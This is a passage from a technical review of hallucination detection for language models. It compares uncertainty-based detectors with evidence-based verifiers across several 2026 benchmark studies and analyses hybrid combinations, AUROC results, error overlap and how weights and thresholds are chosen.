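| Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.709 | 0.832 |
| Perplexity, or average token probability | 0.748 | 0.910 | 0.789 |
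| Length-normalised entropy | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.636 |
| EigenScore | Not tested | 0.730 | 0.734 |
| P(True) or self-evaluation | 0.394 | 0.878 | Not tested |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment classifier | 0.754 | 0.920 | Not tested |
| MIND | 0.747 | 0.869 | Not tested |
| SAPLMA | 0.601 | 0.917 | Not tested |

EigenScore scores nearly the same in both studies that tested it, and length-normalised entropy does so in two of the three studies. The other detectors' scores vary more. Semantic entropy ranges from almost useless to good: it does better than perplexity in *The Illusion of Progress* but much worse in the other two studies. Each test used hundreds or thousands of questions, so sampling error is much too small to explain such gaps.

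The studies differ in many ways that could affect semantic entropy:

| | UniFact | OpenHalDet | *The Illusion of Progress* |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA questions | 500 | About 2,000 in the test portion | 3,842 |
| Extra answers | 5, at temperature 0.8 | 5, at temperature 1.0 | 10, at temperature 1.0 |
| Prompt | The question | The question, after a general instruction to be accurate | A request for a concise answer |
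| Judge model | Qwen2.5-32B, with evidence | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| Abstentions | Treatment in the main results not stated | Excluded | Counted as wrong |

The programs also differ. OpenHalDet groups answers with a different entailment classifier because the one used in some earlier versions wouldn't run on the researchers' system. It also weights each sampled answer by its total probability, so a long answer counts for much less than a short one. UniFact may have cut answers off at 30 tokens, and an incomplete answer is harder to group with a complete one.

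None of the three studies changed these settings one at a time, so their results don't show which differences matter most. A tester could find out with fairly little work by using the same questions in every run and changing a single setting each time.

Detectors with the same name can also use different formulas or prompts. Li and colleagues describe their entropy score as length-normalised, but the formula they give for their program averages the log-probabilities of whole answers without dividing by length. In UniFact, P(True) includes several sampled answers in the prompt, while OpenHalDet's self-evaluation shows the model only the answer it has to judge. The P(True) results are the furthest apart. OpenHalDet seems to reverse scores below 0.5, but this can't explain the gap, since it would only turn 0.394 into 0.606.

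A score for "semantic entropy" or "SAPLMA" applies to one program with one set of settings. UniFact's conclusion that neither kind of detector dominates could change if its weaker hallucination detectors were replaced by versions that work as well as those in other studies. On TriviaQA with Llama, for example, the best verifier in UniFact scored 0.736, while semantic entropy scored 0.832 in *The Illusion of Progress*. These scores don't show that semantic entropy is better, because they come from different sets of answers and no verifier has been run on the set in *The Illusion of Progress*.

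### The same model with and without a search

OpenHalDet doesn't repeat UniFact's comparison, and neither do two other 2026 projects on related questions. Both, however, separate influences that UniFact mixes together.

In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) studied claim verification. They took claims from nine datasets, some written by people, some built from templates and some generated by language models. They ran each claim through three small models, and detectors scored it using the given model's probabilities or internal states. For comparison, they also prompted the same models to judge each claim, once with no evidence and once with the text of five Google results.

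| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted verdict with search results | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 | 0.775 |
| INTRA | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| Prompted verdict without search results | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| MIND | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.691 |
| SAPLMA | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.654 | 0.680 |
| Perplexity | 0.686 | 0.673 | 0.666 | 0.675 |

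The first and third rows show the effect of evidence most clearly, because the model and the task stay the same. Searching raised the average from 0.720 to 0.775. Using a larger model, GPT-4.1, raised it more, to 0.840 without search. A test that gives one kind of detector a much stronger model may therefore mostly measure the difference between the models.

Vazhentsev and colleagues propose a detector called INTRA. In each middle layer, it combines the hidden states of all the claim's tokens into one vector, using learned weights that favour the most informative tokens. A linear probe turns each vector into a score. INTRA then puts the layers' scores on a common scale and adds them using learned weights.

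Vazhentsev and colleagues' claim that INTRA matches the search-based verifier's AUROC in about one-twentieth of the computing time holds only for Llama. On the other two models, INTRA's AUROC is 0.054 and 0.070 lower. Its reported 3-point lead in area under the precision-recall curve is also specific to Llama. Over all three models, the two methods are nearly level on that measure, at 69.0 and 68.9.

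Training data mattered here too. The probes were trained only on claims based on PopQA. Most of them beat both the search-based verifier and GPT-4.1 on new PopQA claims, but they lost this advantage on the other eight datasets. SAPLMA's average of 0.68 falls between its results in the test by Deng and colleagues and those in OpenHalDet.

This experiment provides less evidence about whether a model's signals reveal its own mistakes, because the models read isolated claims, most of which they had not written, without the question or the rest of the answer. The experiment also couldn't test detectors that compare repeated answers, because there was no prompt to repeat.

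The second project is SIRIN, the toolkit by Parchiev and colleagues. They had Qwen3-4B answer questions about a supplied passage, then tested how well several detectors could tell whether the passage supported the answers. This measures detection of unfaithfulness, but it resembles UniFact's comparison without the search step, since every checker gets the right passage.

| Detector | Training on labelled answers | AUROC |
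|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as the checker | Yes | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as the checker | No | 0.846 |
| Best probe on Qwen3-4B's internal states | Yes | 0.784 |
| Combined uncertainty scores from Qwen3-4B | No | 0.690 |
| Qwen3-4B as the checker | No | 0.636 |

Qwen3-4B was the best checker with training and the worst without it. Untrained, it did worse than both a probe on its own hidden states and its own uncertainty scores. Training raised its AUROC by 0.234, far more than the gap between the best checker and the best probe. If Parchiev and colleagues had compared a trained probe only with the untrained checker, internal signals would have looked better than reading the evidence, while comparing the trained checker only with the uncertainty scores would have suggested the opposite.

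### Errors that share one label

UniFact and OpenHalDet give every wrong answer the same label, although some errors may suit one kind of detector better than the other. Kim and colleagues propose dividing errors by asking the question again in different words, with different instructions and sampling settings, but without adding hints. They call the original error a "semantic illusion" if any version produces the correct answer, because the model can evidently reach the right information, and a "confabulation" if every version produces a confident wrong answer. The third group contains questions that the model never gets right but expresses uncertainty about at least once.

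One study re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, using two language models. The detectors gave higher scores to uncertain answers than to either kind of confident error, and performed worst on confabulations. The models' internal states were more useful for detecting confabulations than signals based on the output text were.

Excluding abstentions from a test doesn't remove the whole uncertain group, because Kim and colleagues count a case as uncertain even if the model answers the original question confidently and expresses doubt only when the question is rephrased. A detector could therefore score well in UniFact or OpenHalDet mainly by finding questions on which the model readily expresses doubt when they are rephrased.

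The groups depend on how many paraphrases a tester tries, because one more can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases gave fairly stable results, with labels that agreed with those from 30 paraphrases at about 0.8 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Using about ten would be practical in a test like UniFact, and would show whether verifiers do better on errors that the model repeats under every wording.

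However, the word "confabulation" has two meanings here. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it for questions that a model always gets wrong, whether or not its wrong answers vary. The two definitions overlap, but only Kim and colleagues' definition covers a question that a model answers with the same false name every time.

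### What remains unequal

Running detectors on the same answers gives them the same task, the same labels and the same measure of success. In UniFact, the detectors still differed in almost everything else:

| | Hallucination detectors | Verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the target model | Probabilities, internal states or extra answers | None |
| Evidence | None | Three Wikipedia passages |
| Model that supplies the score | Mostly the target model, with 8 or 14 billion parameters | BERT, with about 110 million, or Qwen2.5-32B |
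| Training | None for 11 detectors, unspecified for SAPLMA and MIND | UniFact's own labels for BERT, none for the prompted model |
| Work for each answer | From almost none to five extra answers | One search and one run of the checker |

The first two differences can't be removed because they define the two kinds of detector, but the others can. A tester could train a probe and a BERT verifier on the same labelled answers, then test both on the same new questions and on a dataset that neither has seen. The target model could also act as the prompted verifier, so that neither kind of detector gains from a larger model. Vazhentsev and colleagues did this with claims, but using a model's own answers would be more informative.

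Two baselines from the previous section, a verifier without evidence and a score computed without the answer, would show how much either kind of detector gains from patterns in the questions.

UniFact doesn't report running times. Searching a local copy of Wikipedia is usually quick, but checking an answer with a 32-billion-parameter model can take more compute than generating it with an 8-billion-parameter model. Perplexity adds almost no compute to generating the answer, while semantic entropy multiplies the compute needed because it samples several answers. A tester with a fixed compute budget could compare the best detector of each kind using the same compute per answer, which might favour a simple probability score over a large verifier or repeated sampling.

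Some users have no choice between the two kinds. For a company that uses a closed model, the results for verifiers and for detectors that compare repeated answers are the most relevant, and a white-box detector's win in UniFact helps little in practice. Someone running an open model on private documents may have access to every internal signal but no trustworthy collection to search.

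## Combining outside evidence with model signals

Verifiers and hallucination detectors did about equally well in UniFact, but two detectors with the same AUROC can make different mistakes. A system that uses both could then catch errors that one misses. Su and colleagues first measured how much the mistakes overlap, then tried two ways of combining the detectors.

### Do the two kinds miss different errors?

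Measuring overlap requires a threshold, so that each detector gives every answer a verdict that is either right or wrong. Suppose detector A gives the right verdict on 340 of 500 answers, detector B on 330, and both on 240:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 240 | 100 |
| A wrong | 90 | 70 |

Su and colleagues calculate three numbers from counts like these:

- Disagreement is the share of answers on which exactly one detector is right. Here it is 190/500, or 0.38.
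- The gain of a perfect chooser is the rise in accuracy if someone always knew which detector to believe. At least one detector is right on 430 answers (0.86), while A alone is right on 340 (0.68), so the gain is 0.18.
- The average correction rate measures how often one detector is right when the other is wrong. A is right on 100 of B's 170 mistakes and B is right on 90 of A's 160. The two rates average about 0.575.

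These are the averages over all pairs of detectors in UniFact:

| Pair | Disagreement | Gain of a perfect chooser | Average correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hallucination detectors | 0.315 | 0.118 | 0.503 |
| Two verifiers | 0.379 | 0.102 | 0.496 |
| One of each | 0.428 | 0.144 | 0.634 |

Mixed pairs have the highest values on all three measures, and Su and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of detector have complementary strengths. But random guessing can also produce high values. If detector A were paired with a coin toss, disagreement would be 0.50 and the gain from a perfect chooser would be 0.16, both higher than the averages for mixed pairs.

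A fairer baseline for the average correction rate is the rate that independent errors would produce. If the errors are independent, A is right as often on B's mistakes as on other answers, so A's correction rate equals its accuracy. The same holds for B, so the average correction rate would equal the two detectors' average accuracy, which is 0.67. The actual rate is lower, at 0.575, so their mistakes overlap more than they would by chance.

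Su and colleagues don't report the detectors' accuracies, but we can estimate them roughly from the three averages. A single pair with the values in the last row would have accuracies of about 74% and 60%. If the two detectors' errors were independent, the pair's average correction rate would be 0.67, slightly above the reported 0.634. The same calculation gives 0.69 for two hallucination detectors and 0.64 for two verifiers, well above the reported 0.503 and 0.496. Detectors of the same kind therefore tend to fail on the same outputs, while detectors of different kinds fail almost independently. The figures give no evidence that either kind is especially good at correcting the other's mistakes.

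Some of the overlap within each kind comes from the choice of detectors. Four of the 13 hallucination detectors are versions of SelfCheckGPT, and the four verifiers are two checkers, each run with two search methods.

Verifiers that use outside evidence and detectors that use model signals plausibly miss different errors. Model signals are weak on errors that come from strong associations, such as the one between Barack Obama and Chicago. Cheang and colleagues found that such errors made up 14% of Llama's completions about the most popular subjects but only 1% of those about the least popular. Wikipedia usually covers popular subjects well, so a verifier has a good chance of catching these errors. With obscure subjects, a search is more likely to fail, but the model's uncertainty is more informative.

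### Averaging the scores

The simplest combination is a weighted average:

combined score = λ × hallucination detector's score + (1 − λ) × verifier's score

Su and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives both scores equal weight. Averaging the scores can remove a false alarm, such as when hallucination detectors flagged the correct answer that John Ford directed *Stagecoach* because its extra detail could be worded in many ways. If entropy gave that answer 0.7 and a verifier that had found a passage naming Ford gave it 0.1, the average would be 0.4, which is below a threshold of 0.5.

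Averaging entropy with the verifier's score can also hide an error. If a model gives a false answer with high confidence, the entropy might be 0. Even if the verifier then gives that answer an error score of 0.9, the average is only 0.45, and the system accepts the answer.

An evidence score and an entropy score need a common scale before they can be averaged. Suppose entropy ranges from 0 to 2 on a set of answers, and one answer has an entropy of 1.4. Dividing by the maximum gives 0.7. If the set also contained a single answer with an entropy of 10, the same 1.4 would become 0.14, and entropy would have little influence on most of the averages. Replacing each score with its rank among validation answers avoids this problem.

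Averaging two detectors' scores helps more when their errors are more independent. For example, two detectors might each have an AUROC of 0.75, with scores for right and wrong answers that follow bell curves of equal width. If their scores are independent among answers with the same label, the average has an AUROC of 0.83. If those scores have a correlation of 0.5, the average reaches only 0.78. If the second detector is instead no better than guessing, the average has an AUROC of 0.68, below the first detector's 0.75.

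### Trusting the verifier when it finds evidence

The second combination is a pipeline that consults the model's signals only if the evidence doesn't settle the matter:

1. The verifier searches for passages and gives one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or not enough information.
2. If the verdict is "supported" or "contradicted", the system accepts it.
3. If the verdict is "not enough information", the system uses the hallucination detector's score instead.

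Suppose a model falsely claims that Michel Legrand and Al Burton composed the theme from *S.W.A.T.* If the search finds the passage about Barry De Vorzon, the verdict is "contradicted" and the system does not use entropy. If the search finds nothing about the composer, the verifier should return "not enough information". The system then checks entropy and would flag the answer if the value is high, such as 0.8.

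The pipeline relies on the verifier to detect when evidence is missing. But in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, nearly all of the verifier's wrong "not enough information" verdicts came when it had all the evidence it needed. They gave the same passages to ten models from eight families and again saw models fail to give a verdict. They also cite Joren and colleagues, who found that small models may abstain even with sufficient evidence, while large ones tend to answer even without it. A pipeline with a small verifier may therefore fail to use good evidence, and one with a large verifier may rarely use the model's signals.

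AUROC also requires the pipeline to rank all the answers together. One option is to score supported answers 0, contradicted answers 1, and the rest by their entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Testers should state the rule they use, because it determines how an uncertain answer ranks against a contradicted one.

### What the combinations achieved in UniFact

Su and colleagues write that hybrids "consistently and significantly outperform all individual approaches". The table compares each hybrid with its components, using mean AUROC over the 12 combinations of model and question set.

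| Combination | Verifier alone | Hallucination detector alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and MIND, averaged | 0.690 | 0.647 | 0.692 |
| BERT and attention-weighted token uncertainty, averaged | 0.685 | 0.652 | 0.715 |
| Prompted model and length-normalised entropy, averaged | 0.651 | 0.688 | 0.716 |
| BERT and length-normalised entropy, averaged | 0.685 | 0.688 | 0.735 |
| Prompted model and length-normalised entropy, pipeline | 0.651 | 0.688 | 0.758 |

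The pipeline's lead of 0.07 over entropy alone, across 12 sets of 500 answers, is too large to be chance. Independent errors are enough to explain the gain from averaging. For the average of the prompted model's score and entropy, the calculation that assumes independent, bell-curve scores predicts a mean of 0.73, and the measured mean was 0.716.

The word "consistently" overstates the results. A hybrid had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 result columns, but each of the five hybrids was best in at least one, so a user would have had to know in advance which to pick. The pipeline alone beat the best single detector in seven columns, five with Llama and two with Qwen. That comparison puts the pipeline at a disadvantage because the best of the 17 single detectors was chosen after the results were known. The pipeline beat both of its own parts in nine columns.

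The pipeline scored 0.496 on Qwen's bridge questions. The prompted verifier had scored 0.505 there and entropy 0.495, so neither gave the pipeline a useful signal. MIND had scored 0.721, and averaging it with BERT gave 0.724.

On PopQA with Llama, the pipeline scored 0.809, which is surprisingly high given that the verifier alone scored 0.487, entropy alone scored 0.585, and averaging the two gave 0.539. Some of the gain may come from better verifier instructions rather than from entropy. When used alone, the verifier had to count missing information as a hallucination, whereas the pipeline needs a verifier that can answer "not enough information". Running the pipeline's verifier alone, with a fixed score of 0.5 for "not enough information", would separate the two effects.

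Su and colleagues also don't report AUROCs for averages of two hallucination detectors or two verifiers, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depends on mixing the two kinds.

### Searching only when a model is uncertain

UniFact's pipeline searches for every answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues put the delay from retrieval at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim, which adds up for long answers. Several systems first estimate a model's uncertainty and search only if it is high. Most of them use the uncertainty of the model doing the checking, so they can also check text from a closed model or a person.

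*Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) describes a system that first checks a claim against one document, such as a medical abstract. A language model splits the claim into facts, and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck estimates the probability that the document supports each one. Facts scoring 0.80 or more count as supported, and those scoring 0.25 or less count as refuted. The system searches the web only for facts that score in between, and it limits the search to sources such as PubMed and the World Health Organization. MiniCheck then scores those facts again with the new evidence added.

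On 300 biomedical claims, the full system had an F1 of 66.7%, compared with 62.0% without the search. With so few claims, the gap of 4.7 points could be partly due to chance. Vinod and Erk report that only a minority of facts triggered a search. The lower cutoff is a weakness because MiniCheck measures support, so it can give a low score to a true fact that the document doesn't mention. The system would then label that fact refuted without looking further.

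Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, use two signals to decide how to search. The first, certainty, is usually the gap between the probabilities the model gives to the verdicts "True" and "False". If these are 0.7 and 0.2, certainty is 0.5. The second, consistency, is based on explanations the model writes, some assuming the claim is true and others assuming it is false. An entailment classifier measures how much the explanations contradict each other. If the model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, its explanations should mention Canberra under either assumption.

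| | Consistent explanations | Conflicting explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Certain verdict | Answer without searching | Search for the point in dispute |
| Uncertain verdict | Ask the model what it is missing, then search for that | Search repeatedly |

With GPT-4o, this method's macro-F1 averaged 0.68 over three datasets, compared with 0.62 for FIRE, which relies on the model's stated confidence. The paper's headline gain of 15.2% on false claims is a relative increase over FIRE, from 0.66 to 0.76. SAFE scored higher than FIRE on those claims, at 0.68.

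Computing the signals could take longer than a search, since three explanations under each assumption would require generating six pieces of text and running the classifier 18 times. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a simpler trigger, in which the system always searches once and then asks the model whether the evidence is sufficient. This brought no clear benefit in most of their tests, although it raised scores by one to four points in a later run where identical requests produced more consistent replies.

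Methods that search for outside evidence only when the model is uncertain can miss its confident mistakes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the system searches for evidence on only the 500 most uncertain answers. If 60 of the wrong answers are among the other 500, even a perfect verifier can catch only 240 of the 300 errors, or 80%. Checking a random sample of those other 500 answers against outside evidence would give an estimate of how many errors the system misses.

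### Letting the data set the weights

Instead of using fixed rules, a tester can use labelled answers to learn how much each signal should count. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this for models that read retrieved passages before answering. Their method, FRANQ, treats an answer that the passages support differently from one that seems to come from the model's memory:

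P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

A small checker estimates the probability that the passages support the answer. Two other estimates give the probability that the answer is true, one if it is supported and one if it is not. For short answers, the first comes from semantic entropy and the second from another measure of disagreement among repeated answers. If the passages support an answer with probability 0.8, and the two estimates are 0.9 and 0.3, then P(true) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the error score is 1 − 0.78 = 0.22.

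FRANQ, a method from Fadeeva and colleagues, uses labelled answers to convert each uncertainty score into a probability, with separate conversions for supported and unsupported answers. This conversion matters more to FRANQ's performance than the formula that combines the scores. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.553 without the conversion and 0.631 with it, compared with 0.629 for the best single signal. Over four models, FRANQ's lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.002 to 0.022. About 120 labelled short answers were enough for the conversion, and with this little data FRANQ did better than XGBoost, a more flexible classifier.

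FRANQ's results were less consistent on long answers. One version, which used the same conversion for all claims, had the highest area under the precision-recall curve of any method with Gemma 4B and the lowest with Llama 3.1 8B. FRANQ added 1.7 seconds to the 2.2 seconds needed to generate each answer, but this figure seems to be for the long-answer version. The short-answer version also has to generate repeated answers.

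FRANQ also shows that model signals can help when the evidence is wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues rewrote half of the retrieved passages to include plausible errors, such as a changed date. Scoring answers by how well the passages supported them then gave an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.66. Scoring them by the probability the model assigned to them without the passages gave 0.80, and combining the two scores gave 0.81. UniFact's pipeline lacks this protection because it accepts any verdict of "supported".

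Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, trained a logistic regression to estimate the chance that the system's verdict on a claim is right. It uses the same kind of formula as a linear probe and takes seven features, including an entailment-based evidence score, the average log-probability of the checker's output, and the share of up to 16 generated verdicts that agree. They trained it on 10,000 claims from the VitaminC dataset and tested it on FEVER.

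The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if not), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.083, compared with 0.161 without the classifier. But the underlying language model scored 0.095 by itself, so the net improvement was small. Accuracy on FEVER rose from 74.5% to 84.7%, mostly because the system used evidence to choose among the generated verdicts. Without that step, accuracy was 76.2%.

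Some of these gains may come from combining any two different signals. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) combined semantic entropy with token probabilities, without using outside evidence. They tested 13 methods on 26 combinations of dataset and model. A classifier trained on both signals did best in nearly half of the combinations, but on every dataset the best method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

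They also tried a rule much like UniFact's pipeline. It used semantic entropy if ten sampled answers differed in meaning, and a classifier based on token probabilities if they all agreed. On one set of financial questions with GPT-5.4, this rule had an AUROC of 0.409, below the 0.492 of semantic entropy alone. The two methods' scores aren't directly comparable, so answers scored by one may have been ranked wrongly against answers scored by the other.

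### Choosing weights and thresholds

A combination has more settings than a single detector, and the tester should choose all of them on validation answers. With a split like OpenHalDet's, the tester could train any probe or BERT verifier on the training part, then set the weights and threshold on the validation part. The weights should come from answers that the probe hasn't seen. A probe looks unusually accurate on its own training answers, so a classifier fitted to those scores would rely too heavily on the probe.

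Equal weights are a good default because they need no tuning. A tester can try other values of λ on the 200 validation answers, but with so few answers, small differences in AUROC are mostly noise. The choice of detectors is also a setting, so picking the best of UniFact's five hybrids for each dataset would need its own validation data.

The threshold for flagging an answer should apply to the combined score. Pawar and colleagues report how many errors each method detects at false-alarm rates from 1% to 15%, which suits a team that can review only a limited number of flagged answers. To allow 5% false alarms, a tester with 200 correct validation answers would set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score among those answers.

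A system that searches only when uncertain also needs cutoffs to decide when to search. Vinod and Erk took the range of 0.25 to 0.80 from a separate study of MiniCheck, while Wang and colleagues set theirs by inspecting the distributions of the certainty and consistency scores. A tester could instead try several ranges on validation answers, record the number of searches and errors caught for each, and keep the range that catches the most errors within the search budget.

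The final test should compare the combined detector with each of its parts alone and with the average score of two hallucination detectors that don't use search, all on the same answers. If the average does as well as the combined detector, the search isn't worth running.
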